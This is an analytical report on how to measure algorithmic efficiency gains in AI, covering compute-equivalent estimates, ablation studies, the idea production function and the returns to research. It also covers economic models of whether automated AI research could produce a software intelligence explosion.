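The Median Group, a small research organization, used a list of insights to forecast when AI will reach human level. The group assumed that AI progress depends on accumulating insights, which it defined as fundamental advances in understanding that improve what a system can do without using more resources. This definition is meant to separate ideas from computing power. The group listed past insights, dated each by its first appearance, and used the growth of the running total to estimate how many arrive each year. The model's user estimates how far the field has come, which determines how many insights are still missing.

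Suppose, using invented numbers, that the list has 100 insights and the field produces 1.3 a year. A user who thinks AI research is two-thirds of the way to its goal expects another 50 insights, which would take about 38 years. A user who thinks it is 80% of the way expects another 25, which would take about 19. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a guess about how far the field has come, the same guess that made the answers to Hanson's question so unreliable. It also assumes that every insight is equally useful and that more computing power can't replace a missing one.

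Dating and counting insights requires many judgement calls. Researchers described versions of backpropagation in the 1970s, but most people learned about it from a 1986 paper. A list could count attention and the Transformer as one insight or two. Recent ideas are especially hard to judge, because some that seem important now will turn out not to matter, and the value of others isn't clear yet.

The numbers are also too small to show much about a change in the rate. Suppose a list contains 8 insights from one decade and 13 from the next, an apparent increase of 63%. If the underlying rate was constant, each of the 21 insights was equally likely to fall in either decade, as in a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 8, in either direction, would then occur about 38% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.38).

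This doesn't show that the rate was constant. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of almost 40% to more than a fourfold increase. With 21 insights, the split between the two decades would have to be at least 16 to 5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the rate had doubled, a split that uneven would occur only about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the list would need about 70 insights from the two decades. The same arithmetic applies to a count based on paired comparisons.

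Including less important ideas makes a list longer, but it starts to fill the list with incremental improvements. This calculation also underestimates how long a list must be to distinguish a real acceleration from a chance cluster, because it assumes that insights arrive independently. In practice, one idea often leads quickly to several others, so the counts vary more from decade to decade than the calculation assumes.

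## How much of AI's efficiency gain came from new ideas

A list of insights gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor trick. Studies of algorithmic efficiency instead measure each improvement by how much training compute it saves. Researchers can then estimate what share of total progress came from a few ideas, even when there are too few to reveal a trend.

The usual unit is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10^20 operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs 10^19, the gain is 10×. The gain can vary with the size of the training run, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function. If A is the old method and A′ the new one, f(C) is the number that makes this statement true:

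A′ with compute C / f(C) performs as well as A with compute C

An improvement is scale-invariant if its efficiency gain, f(C), is the same for every training run. It is scale-dependent if the gain changes with scale, for example from 10 for small runs to 100 for large ones. The gain can also shrink with scale. For example, the advantage of newer optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

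### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate comes from historical models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results from 2012 to 2023 and found 231 models with enough information about their size, training data and test scores. They fitted variations of this formula:

loss = a / N_eff^α + b / D_eff^β

N_eff is the number of parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year, and D_eff is the amount of training text multiplied by a similar factor with its own growth rate. The other letters are constants chosen to fit the data. If a 2020 model matches a 2016 model that had twice as many parameters and the same amount of text, the difference counts as better methods in this formula. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so adding the two growth rates gives a rate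 for compute.

By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and calculated a total gain of about 22,000×. Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, which is the span of the dataset.

Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and their data show no gain as large as 10,000×. The extrapolation is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, the two ends of the halving time's confidence interval give total gains of about 190× and 17 million×.

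The formula can't show whether progress came steadily or in jumps, because it assumes a constant growth rate. Ho and colleagues also tested for a single change in that rate, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, but the other dates made little difference. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence of an acceleration.

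Another problem is that compute and the quality of methods are correlated. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their method is, which the dataset doesn't fully record. Suppose researchers publish a small model only if its method is unusually good, but publish large models regardless. The published small models will then look almost as good as the large ones, so extra compute will seem to achieve little, and the formula will attribute too much of the improvement over time to better methods.

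The bias could also go the other way, for example if developers save their largest training runs for their best methods. But according to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argues that a correction might reduce the estimate by about a factor of ten, which would bring it from 22,000× down to about 2,200×.

### Removing one component at a time

Ablation experiments avoid this problem by testing methods directly. Researchers take a modern model, replace one component with an older version, retrain it, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. In a study first posted in November 2025 and later revised, Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer of just 3.6 million parameters.

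| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each layer's main computation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Replacing plain gradient descent with the AdamW optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a newer activation function | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for changing the learning rate during training | under 1.05× |

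Gundlach and colleagues reverted several components at once and found that their combined gain was smaller than the product of their separate gains. Forecasters often assume that such gains multiply, so that a 2× gain and a 3× gain make 6×. The separate gains for four post-2017 changes multiply to 3.55×, but the measured combined gain was 1.33×. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

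They compare this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The car might run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. Someone who tested every part this way would credit each with too much of the improvement.

The size of the discrepancy depends on how it is measured. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs gave 2.7× and 5.9×, so the four later changes may combine better than the first comparison suggests.

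In either case, the tested changes account for less than a 10× gain at this scale. Three other sources of progress were hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough estimates from other studies. These were 2× for mixture of experts (a design that activates only part of the network for each input), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers. Multiplying all the gains together gives about 76×. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 290 times as large.

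### Gains that grow with scale

To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results of each type:

loss = 1.9 + a × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss that any model could reach on this text. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times more compute therefore removes about 19% of the Transformer's loss above that floor, but only 14% of the LSTM's, so the Transformer's advantage grows as loss falls. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to get within 3.4 points of the floor, and 29 times less to get within 2.5 points. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the changes made after 2017 hardly affected how performance scales.

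To estimate the value of the Chinchilla correction, they assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Their equation gives almost no waste at 10^19 operations, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, and about 46 at 10^25. This supports the suggestion in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted so long because it wasted little compute in smaller runs. But the calculation assumes that developers had been following the 2020 rule, and for many models nobody outside the companies knows whether they did.

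Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. If two changes bring 10× each, for a total of 100×, each gets half the credit. The first two rows make up 88% of the total.

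The total corresponds to an average gain of about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. This total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data and tokenizers, which the table leaves out because their effects are too uncertain, could account for most of the difference. If Whitfill is right that the older estimate is too high, there may be no missing gains to explain.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

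These totals assume that the curves hold over a 65,000-fold increase in compute beyond the largest Transformer in the experiment, which used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Varying the exponents in a different way gave a range of 17× to more than 2 million×. In all these calculations, the Transformer and Chinchilla provided most of the gain.

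The LSTM may also be a weak baseline, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both, and they improved the LSTM by dropping a technique that its earlier developers had recommended, but someone might still find settings that let LSTMs scale better. On the other hand, the experiment may underestimate the Transformer's advantage, because it used passages of only 128 tokens (words or parts of words), and Ho and colleagues note that the advantage may be greater on long texts.

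Other estimates of the Transformer's gain vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77× at the scale of 2017 training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated 7.2×, with a confidence interval from 3.3× to 45.7×. They cite an earlier comparison on machine translation by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found 61×.

If the 2023 figures are roughly right, most of the efficiency gain in large models came from new ideas. The exact share depends on which advances count as conceptual, a problem discussed at the start of this report. It is 72% if only the Transformer counts, and 88% if Chinchilla does too. Including the higher estimates for data and tokenizers would lower those shares to about 60% and 74%.

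Even the Transformer's 72% came from several ideas. The architecture combined attention, layer normalization, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. All three already existed in 2017, so the 352× gain measures the value of combining them.

For small models, however, at 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms might have brought an efficiency gain of only about 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give for hardware over the same period.

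### How efficiency can rise without new ideas

If an idea becomes more valuable as training runs grow, measured efficiency can keep rising for years after the idea appears. Suppose a new method matches the old one at 10^16 operations and its advantage then grows with the fourth root of compute:

f(C) = (C / 10^16)^(1/4)

| Compute the old method needs | Compute the new method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
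| 10^16 | 10^16 | 1× |
| 10^20 | 10^19 | 10× |
| 10^24 | 10^22 | 100× |
| 10^28 | 10^25 | 1,000× |

The new method's advantage over the old one grows tenfold with every 1,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1× a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase takes about five years, and the efficiency gain grows by a factor of 4.1^(1/3), or about 1.6, each year. An analyst would therefore measure 60% annual progress in algorithms, even though nobody had contributed a new idea since the first year.

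More generally, if f(C) grows as C^p, the gain grows as the compute developers actually use raised to the power p / (1 − p). With p = 1/4, that power is 1/3.

Historical data can't easily distinguish efficiency gains that depend on compute from a steady flow of new ideas. Compute grew roughly exponentially, so gains that depend on it also look exponential over time. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their formula in which the scaling exponents could differ or change, and these predicted the data almost as well as their preferred version.

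The distinction matters for forecasts. In the example, efficiency growth would fall from 60% to 26% a year if companies increased compute by only 2× a year instead of 4.1×. This would look like a slowdown in research, even though neither case involves any new ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual measure of algorithmic progress to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth left over after counting labour and capital. In the standard model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Analysts calculate A by dividing capability by compute. As an extreme alternative, the paper considers:

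capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A is 1,000 and compute, T, is 100. Capability is then 100 × 100, so measured efficiency is only 100. If compute rises to 1,000, measured efficiency rises tenfold because the existing algorithms now have enough compute. If compute then stops growing, better algorithms bring no further gain.

The paper treats Gundlach and colleagues' evidence against the standard model as conclusive, which seems too strong for a result based on such small models. But evidence from translation and speech recognition also suggests that the Transformer's advantage is large or grows with scale, so a purely scale-invariant model is hard to defend.

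### Choosing what to compare with

The growth rate also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of Transformers that all use mixture of experts and are trained with more and more compute. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays constant at 2× when they are compared with Transformers that don't use mixture of experts.

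An analyst who wants to detect new ideas should therefore compare each year's methods with the previous year's. Davidson describes how a company could do this without letting growth in its training compute inflate the result. In his hypothetical example, efficiency rises 3.3× between 2025 and 2026, while the company's training compute triples. To correct for scale, the company would train the 2026 algorithms with only the 2025 amount of compute, 10^25 operations. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5×.

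Davidson thinks the bias is small if companies measure their progress every few months, because budgets don't grow much in that time. The bias is far more serious for a comparison between 2012 and 2023.

Multiplying a series of yearly gains would show more accurately when ideas arrived, but it would understate how much they eventually matter. If developers adopt the method in the table when their budget is 10^19 operations, it is counted once, as a 10× gain, even though the same method is worth 100× at 10^22 operations.

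The target level of performance also matters. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, shows how quickly the compute needed to classify images fell for different levels of accuracy.

| Target accuracy | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

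The last row would mean a gain of almost 250,000× in a year. Some older methods stop improving before they reach a high target, however much compute they use, so the calculated gain becomes enormous as the target approaches the best accuracy anyone has achieved. An easier target gives more stable results but may miss ideas whose main benefit is to make higher performance possible.

### More recent estimates

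The estimate of about 6× a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI researchers wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind in December 2025, uses benchmark scores instead of loss. They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Each benchmark has a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals that difficulty should score 50%. They then used a simple relation between capability and training compute:

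capability = k × log(compute) + b

The number k measures the benefit of extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models in the same family use the same training recipe at different sizes, so differences in their capability should come from compute alone. This helps with the problem Whitfill identified, but only for k.

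The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The yearly efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×. This estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 models have a k of 0.20 and imply a gain of 4× a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 models have a k of 0.12 and imply 20×. With statistical uncertainty included, the estimates range from 1×, or no progress, to 50×.

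The model also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale. The researchers say they didn't have enough data to test this. If the assumption is wrong, some of the 6× comes from older ideas becoming more valuable as compute grew.

Their data also show how hard it is to link a change in the rate of progress to a particular idea. From about April 2024, the leading models' capabilities began improving nearly twice as fast. The researchers associate faster progress with reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release o1 until that September. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

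In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish similarly said that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms and that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute use, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The company's figure of under 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN notes, so counting later stages of training would not make the total much larger.

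Some of Kaplan's figures show that capabilities can improve a lot without better pretraining. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The test settings varied, so small differences may not mean much.

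Ho and colleagues' 2024 study and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments leave out these later stages of training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as using 10 times more pretraining compute would, though reasoning models also cost much more to run.

Kaplan's claim is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. The table shows how much of the growth in the logarithm of effective compute would come from algorithms at different rates of efficiency growth, assuming training compute grows 4.1× a year.

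| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | Epoch AI, lowest estimate | 0% |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 34% |
| 6× | Epoch AI, central estimate | 56% |
| 50× | Epoch AI, highest estimate | 73% |

An outside guess in the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* is that new ideas account for 60% to 80% of the gain. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing the training compute of each model. If compute had barely grown, larger runs couldn't have made older ideas much more valuable, so newer methods would have to explain most of the improvement. An upper limit of 10^26 operations doesn't show how quickly compute grew.

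Neither Epoch AI's estimate nor Kaplan's statement separates new ideas from refinements. A 10× gain could come from one idea that saves 90% of compute or from ten refinements of 1.26× each, if their effects multiply. Both estimates also count better training data as algorithmic progress, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that data contributed more than changes to the models did. To separate these sources, researchers would have to repeat Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with the methods of 2024 to 2026, at a scale large enough to reveal scale-dependent gains. They would also need access to methods that companies haven't published.

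## When a growing stock of ideas produces hyperbolic growth

To turn an efficiency estimate into a forecast, we need to know how the pace would change if more researchers joined the field, or as the easy improvements ran out. Economists describe this with an idea production function, in a form that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = d × L^a × A^b

A is the stock of ideas, expressed here as algorithmic efficiency, so A = 2 means a result takes half the compute it took at A = 1. L is research effort, d is a constant, and dA/dt is the yearly increase in A. If a = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and a is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. If b = 1, a fixed group of researchers raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If b is below 1, the percentage shrinks, which economists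 describe as ideas getting harder to find.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known evidence for a b below 1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity as growth divided by the effective number of researchers. Research productivity fell sharply in the industries, products and firms studied. The paper's main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Maintaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

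We can get a rough value of b from this example. For growth to stay steady, the extra researchers must exactly offset the extra difficulty:

a × (doublings of L) = (1 − b) × (doublings of A)

An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for 40 years, it doubled 20 times. If a = 1, then 1 − b = 4.2/20, so b is about 0.8.

For the economy as a whole, b appears to be much lower. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes Bloom and colleagues' finding that US research productivity halves every 13 years, a fall of about 5.3% a year. If technology improved by about 1.7% a year over the same period, 1 − b is roughly 3 and b is about −2.

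Whether ideas get "harder" to find also depends on the benchmark. With b = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in A makes each researcher's contribution ten times larger in absolute terms but only a tenth as large as a percentage of A. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, asks why the percentage should be the standard. The question is reasonable, but the answer doesn't affect the forecast, which depends on a and b.

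### When AI does the research

Human researchers don't multiply because algorithms improve, but AI researchers could. Suppose AI systems can do all the research and a company has a fixed amount of hardware to run them on. If efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = k × A^p, where p = a + b

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces this step back to Ray Solomonoff, who used it in 1985 to model computers that speed up Moore's law. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls over time. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and in the formula A reaches infinity after 1/(p − 1) years if it starts at 1 and initially grows at 100% a year.

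| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 | infinite |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 | – |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite | – |

Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with hyperbolic growth. The chip figures, a = 1 and b = 0.8, give p = 1.8. If better chips supplied all of the research input, ideas about chips could get much harder to find and growth would still be hyperbolic. Better chips can't supply all of it, because the research spending that Bloom and colleagues measure also pays for equipment. The figures for the whole economy give p = −1, which is far too low for hyperbolic growth.

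Almost nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord treats the date at which the equation gives an infinite value as a sign that the equation must stop working before then, much as an animal population eventually stops growing exponentially because it runs out of food.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The debate is mostly about a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve their own software fast enough to keep accelerating progress without any additional hardware. Researchers usually report the returns to research:

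r = a / (1 − b)

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. As long as b is below 1, r > 1 is equivalent to p > 1. Under steady growth, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in logarithms.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines several efficiency studies and estimates that efficiency grows at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5×), while research staff at leading labs grows at 0.86 (about 2.4×), a ratio of 1.07. The paper compares this ratio with earlier estimates by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Its comparison table also includes two estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

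| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |

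Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The result also depends heavily on which efficiency study one uses. If staff grows 2.4× a year, r exceeds 1 only if efficiency grows faster than that. The 2.1× a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for 2012 to 2023 would give an r of 0.86, and Epoch AI's central estimate of 6× would give 2.1. The comparison is rough because these studies cover different periods.

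*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the most prominent case that an explosion is possible. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper averages Ho and Whitfill's results for three fields to get a = 1.40 and b = −0.01, so p = 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, software progress is ten times faster than today after about 17 months. The same equation gives infinite efficiency at about 19 months, so the tenfold forecast comes from close to the point where the equation must fail.

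The value of a is also suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace by a factor of 2.6, whereas the usual assumption is that researchers get in each other's way and a is at most 1. We can estimate only the ratio r from steady growth, and many pairs of a and b give the same ratio. If we keep their r of about 1.39 but set a to 1, b becomes 0.28. The condition for an explosion is unchanged, but the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17.

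Tadepalli reaches a more cautious conclusion with a model that separates efficiency from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In a model based only on efficiency, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If AI can't do some necessary tasks, the humans who do them limit the pace of research, however many AI workers there are. If AI can do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, a company has to spread the same computing power over more of them.

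An explosion in this model therefore requires both kinds of returns to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, though Tadepalli doesn't treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. When the simulations are ranked by rate of efficiency progress, explosions occurred in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

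Several problems could bias estimates of r. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew quickly during the years these studies cover, so gains that depend on larger training runs may look like returns to research. In the earlier example of a method whose advantage grows with scale, dividing the 60% annual gain by the growth in staff would give an r of 0.55, although nobody had any new ideas and the true value is zero. But most studies leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that research at AI companies draws on academic work. If academic effort has grown more slowly than company staff, counting only the companies overstates the growth in effort and makes the estimate of r too low.

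Other researchers rely less on a single ratio. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that software feedback alone would sustain acceleration, and about a 65% chance that feedback through better chip technology would. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback across the whole economy. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years.

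### Compute for experiments

All of this assumes that more AI researchers are enough. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and in a software explosion the supply of hardware is fixed. The simplest way to include experiment compute, K, is:

dA/dt = d × (K^w × L^(1 − w))^a × A^b

Here w is the weight of compute in research. If K stays fixed while L grows with A, the exponent becomes p = (1 − w) × a + b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, p is 1.5 without the compute term, and the formula diverges after two years. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, p falls to 0.83 and growth slows down.

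Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies. If that share equals w, the returns in the table shrink to a third of their size. The highest central estimate would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, although the top of its range would still be just above 1. Ho and Whitfill also calculated returns directly from OpenAI's growth in staff and compute. Their inputs give about 0.96 before the correction for fixed compute and about 0.3 after it.

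In this version, labour can still substitute for compute, but with diminishing returns. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if labour and compute have equal weight, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much labour. Sustaining the faster pace then takes even more labour, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

If compute and labour are stronger complements, adding labour can speed up progress only up to a limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. With equal weights on compute and labour, the same formula implies that 100 times as much labour gives a speedup of about 6. Such a limit rules out infinite growth, but a thirtyfold speedup would still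 fit a year of progress into about 12 days.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, or how easily labour can replace compute. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to examine how much compute each company bought per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can replace compute well enough for the original condition, a + b > 1, to apply. If it is below 1, an explosion requires b itself to exceed 1. If b did exceed 1, human researchers alone could have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

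Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which favours an explosion. But a company training larger models may also need larger experiments. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour is useless without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments a company can run, because they make the experiments and the largest models more efficient by the same factor.

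The data don't show which of these results is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong.

It's also unclear how large the experiments need to be. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find. The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM is consistent with this. But researchers already use small training runs to predict the results of larger ones, and AI systems might get better at this. In Whitfill and Wu's model, these predictions would have to keep improving to remove the bottleneck, because a one-time improvement wouldn't be enough.

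### The length of each round

AI systems improve in discrete rounds, because a person or an AI system has to find a better method, train a model with it and put that model to work. If every round takes at least a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year, and the stock of ideas, A, stays finite however large the jumps are. Ord shows that A can become infinite by a finite date only if the rounds shrink toward zero length fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Otherwise, growth can be faster than exponential for a long time, but A stays finite at every date.

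For the 17-month forecast to hold, efficiency would have to double in about 2.6 months by the third doubling and in about two weeks by the ninth. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies would therefore need much shorter training runs, larger efficiency gains from each run, or improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch.

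### Why early data can't settle the form

Suppose one quantity follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t/10), which becomes infinite in year 10, and another grows exponentially from the same starting point at the same initial rate.

| Year | Hyperbolic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.65 |
| 7 | 3.33 | 2.01 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 2.46 |

After three years the two differ by only 6%. An analyst would choose the exponential that best fits the data, which makes the two even harder to tell apart. An exponential with a rate of 11.9% instead of 10% matches the hyperbola in year 3 and stays within about 2% of it until then. No estimate of algorithmic efficiency is nearly that precise, so most of the warning time will have passed before the difference is obvious.

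A clear acceleration wouldn't show that growth is hyperbolic either. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth is faster than exponential, but the measure never becomes infinite. Whether A becomes infinite depends on the whole future relationship between A and its rate of increase, which we can't infer from a few years of data. Ord would still count measured returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

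Forecasters can also report different kinds of growth for the same progress because they use different scales. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating system. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

### What each instrument could contribute

Since the shape of the curve reveals so little, forecasters need separate evidence on the parameters.

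| Instrument | What it could inform | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency estimates | Growth of A | Many include gains from larger training runs |
| Controlled re-evaluations | Corrections to the growth of A | Nobody has retested a random sample of methods |
| Counts of staff or papers | Growth of L | They miss ideas borrowed from elsewhere |
| Tests of how much AI speeds up researchers | How L grows with A | Faster coding may not mean faster research |
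| Company spending on staff and compute | The weight of compute and how easily labour replaces it | Companies publish few of these figures |
| Lists of insights | The number of new ideas | Nobody knows how much efficiency an average insight adds |
| Disruption and novelty scores | None of the parameters directly | They don't measure efficiency or research effort |

METR (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, considers the link from better AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the feedback loop, which makes the fourth row especially valuable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that companies track their number of researchers, their division of compute and spending, and how researchers spend their time. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures from public sources.

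Separating a from b is harder because under steady growth researchers can observe only their combination, r. They would need cases in which effort suddenly jumps while the stock of ideas stays about the same. Ho and Whitfill propose a similar experiment for compute, in which researchers would get randomly chosen budgets and the experiment would measure how much they discover.

### Why a falling CD index doesn't measure b

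The decline in average disruption scores wouldn't work as an estimate of b, although both seem to show that ideas are getting harder to find. In the earlier invented example, the field's average score fell by 94% between 1970 and 2010 as the number of papers grew 16-fold, even though the field still produced 200 breakthroughs a year. No published study appears to have derived either measure from the other.

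Suppose research effort also grew 16-fold, and a = 1. If each breakthrough raises efficiency by 0.1%, efficiency grows by about 20% every year. Sustaining that rate takes 16 times the effort by the end, so b is about 0.65. If each breakthrough instead adds a fixed amount, equal to 0.1% of the 1970 level, efficiency rises ninefold in 40 years and b is about −1.3. When AI does the research, growth is hyperbolic in the first field (p = 1.65) and slows in the second (p = −0.3), even though the two fields have identical disruption scores.

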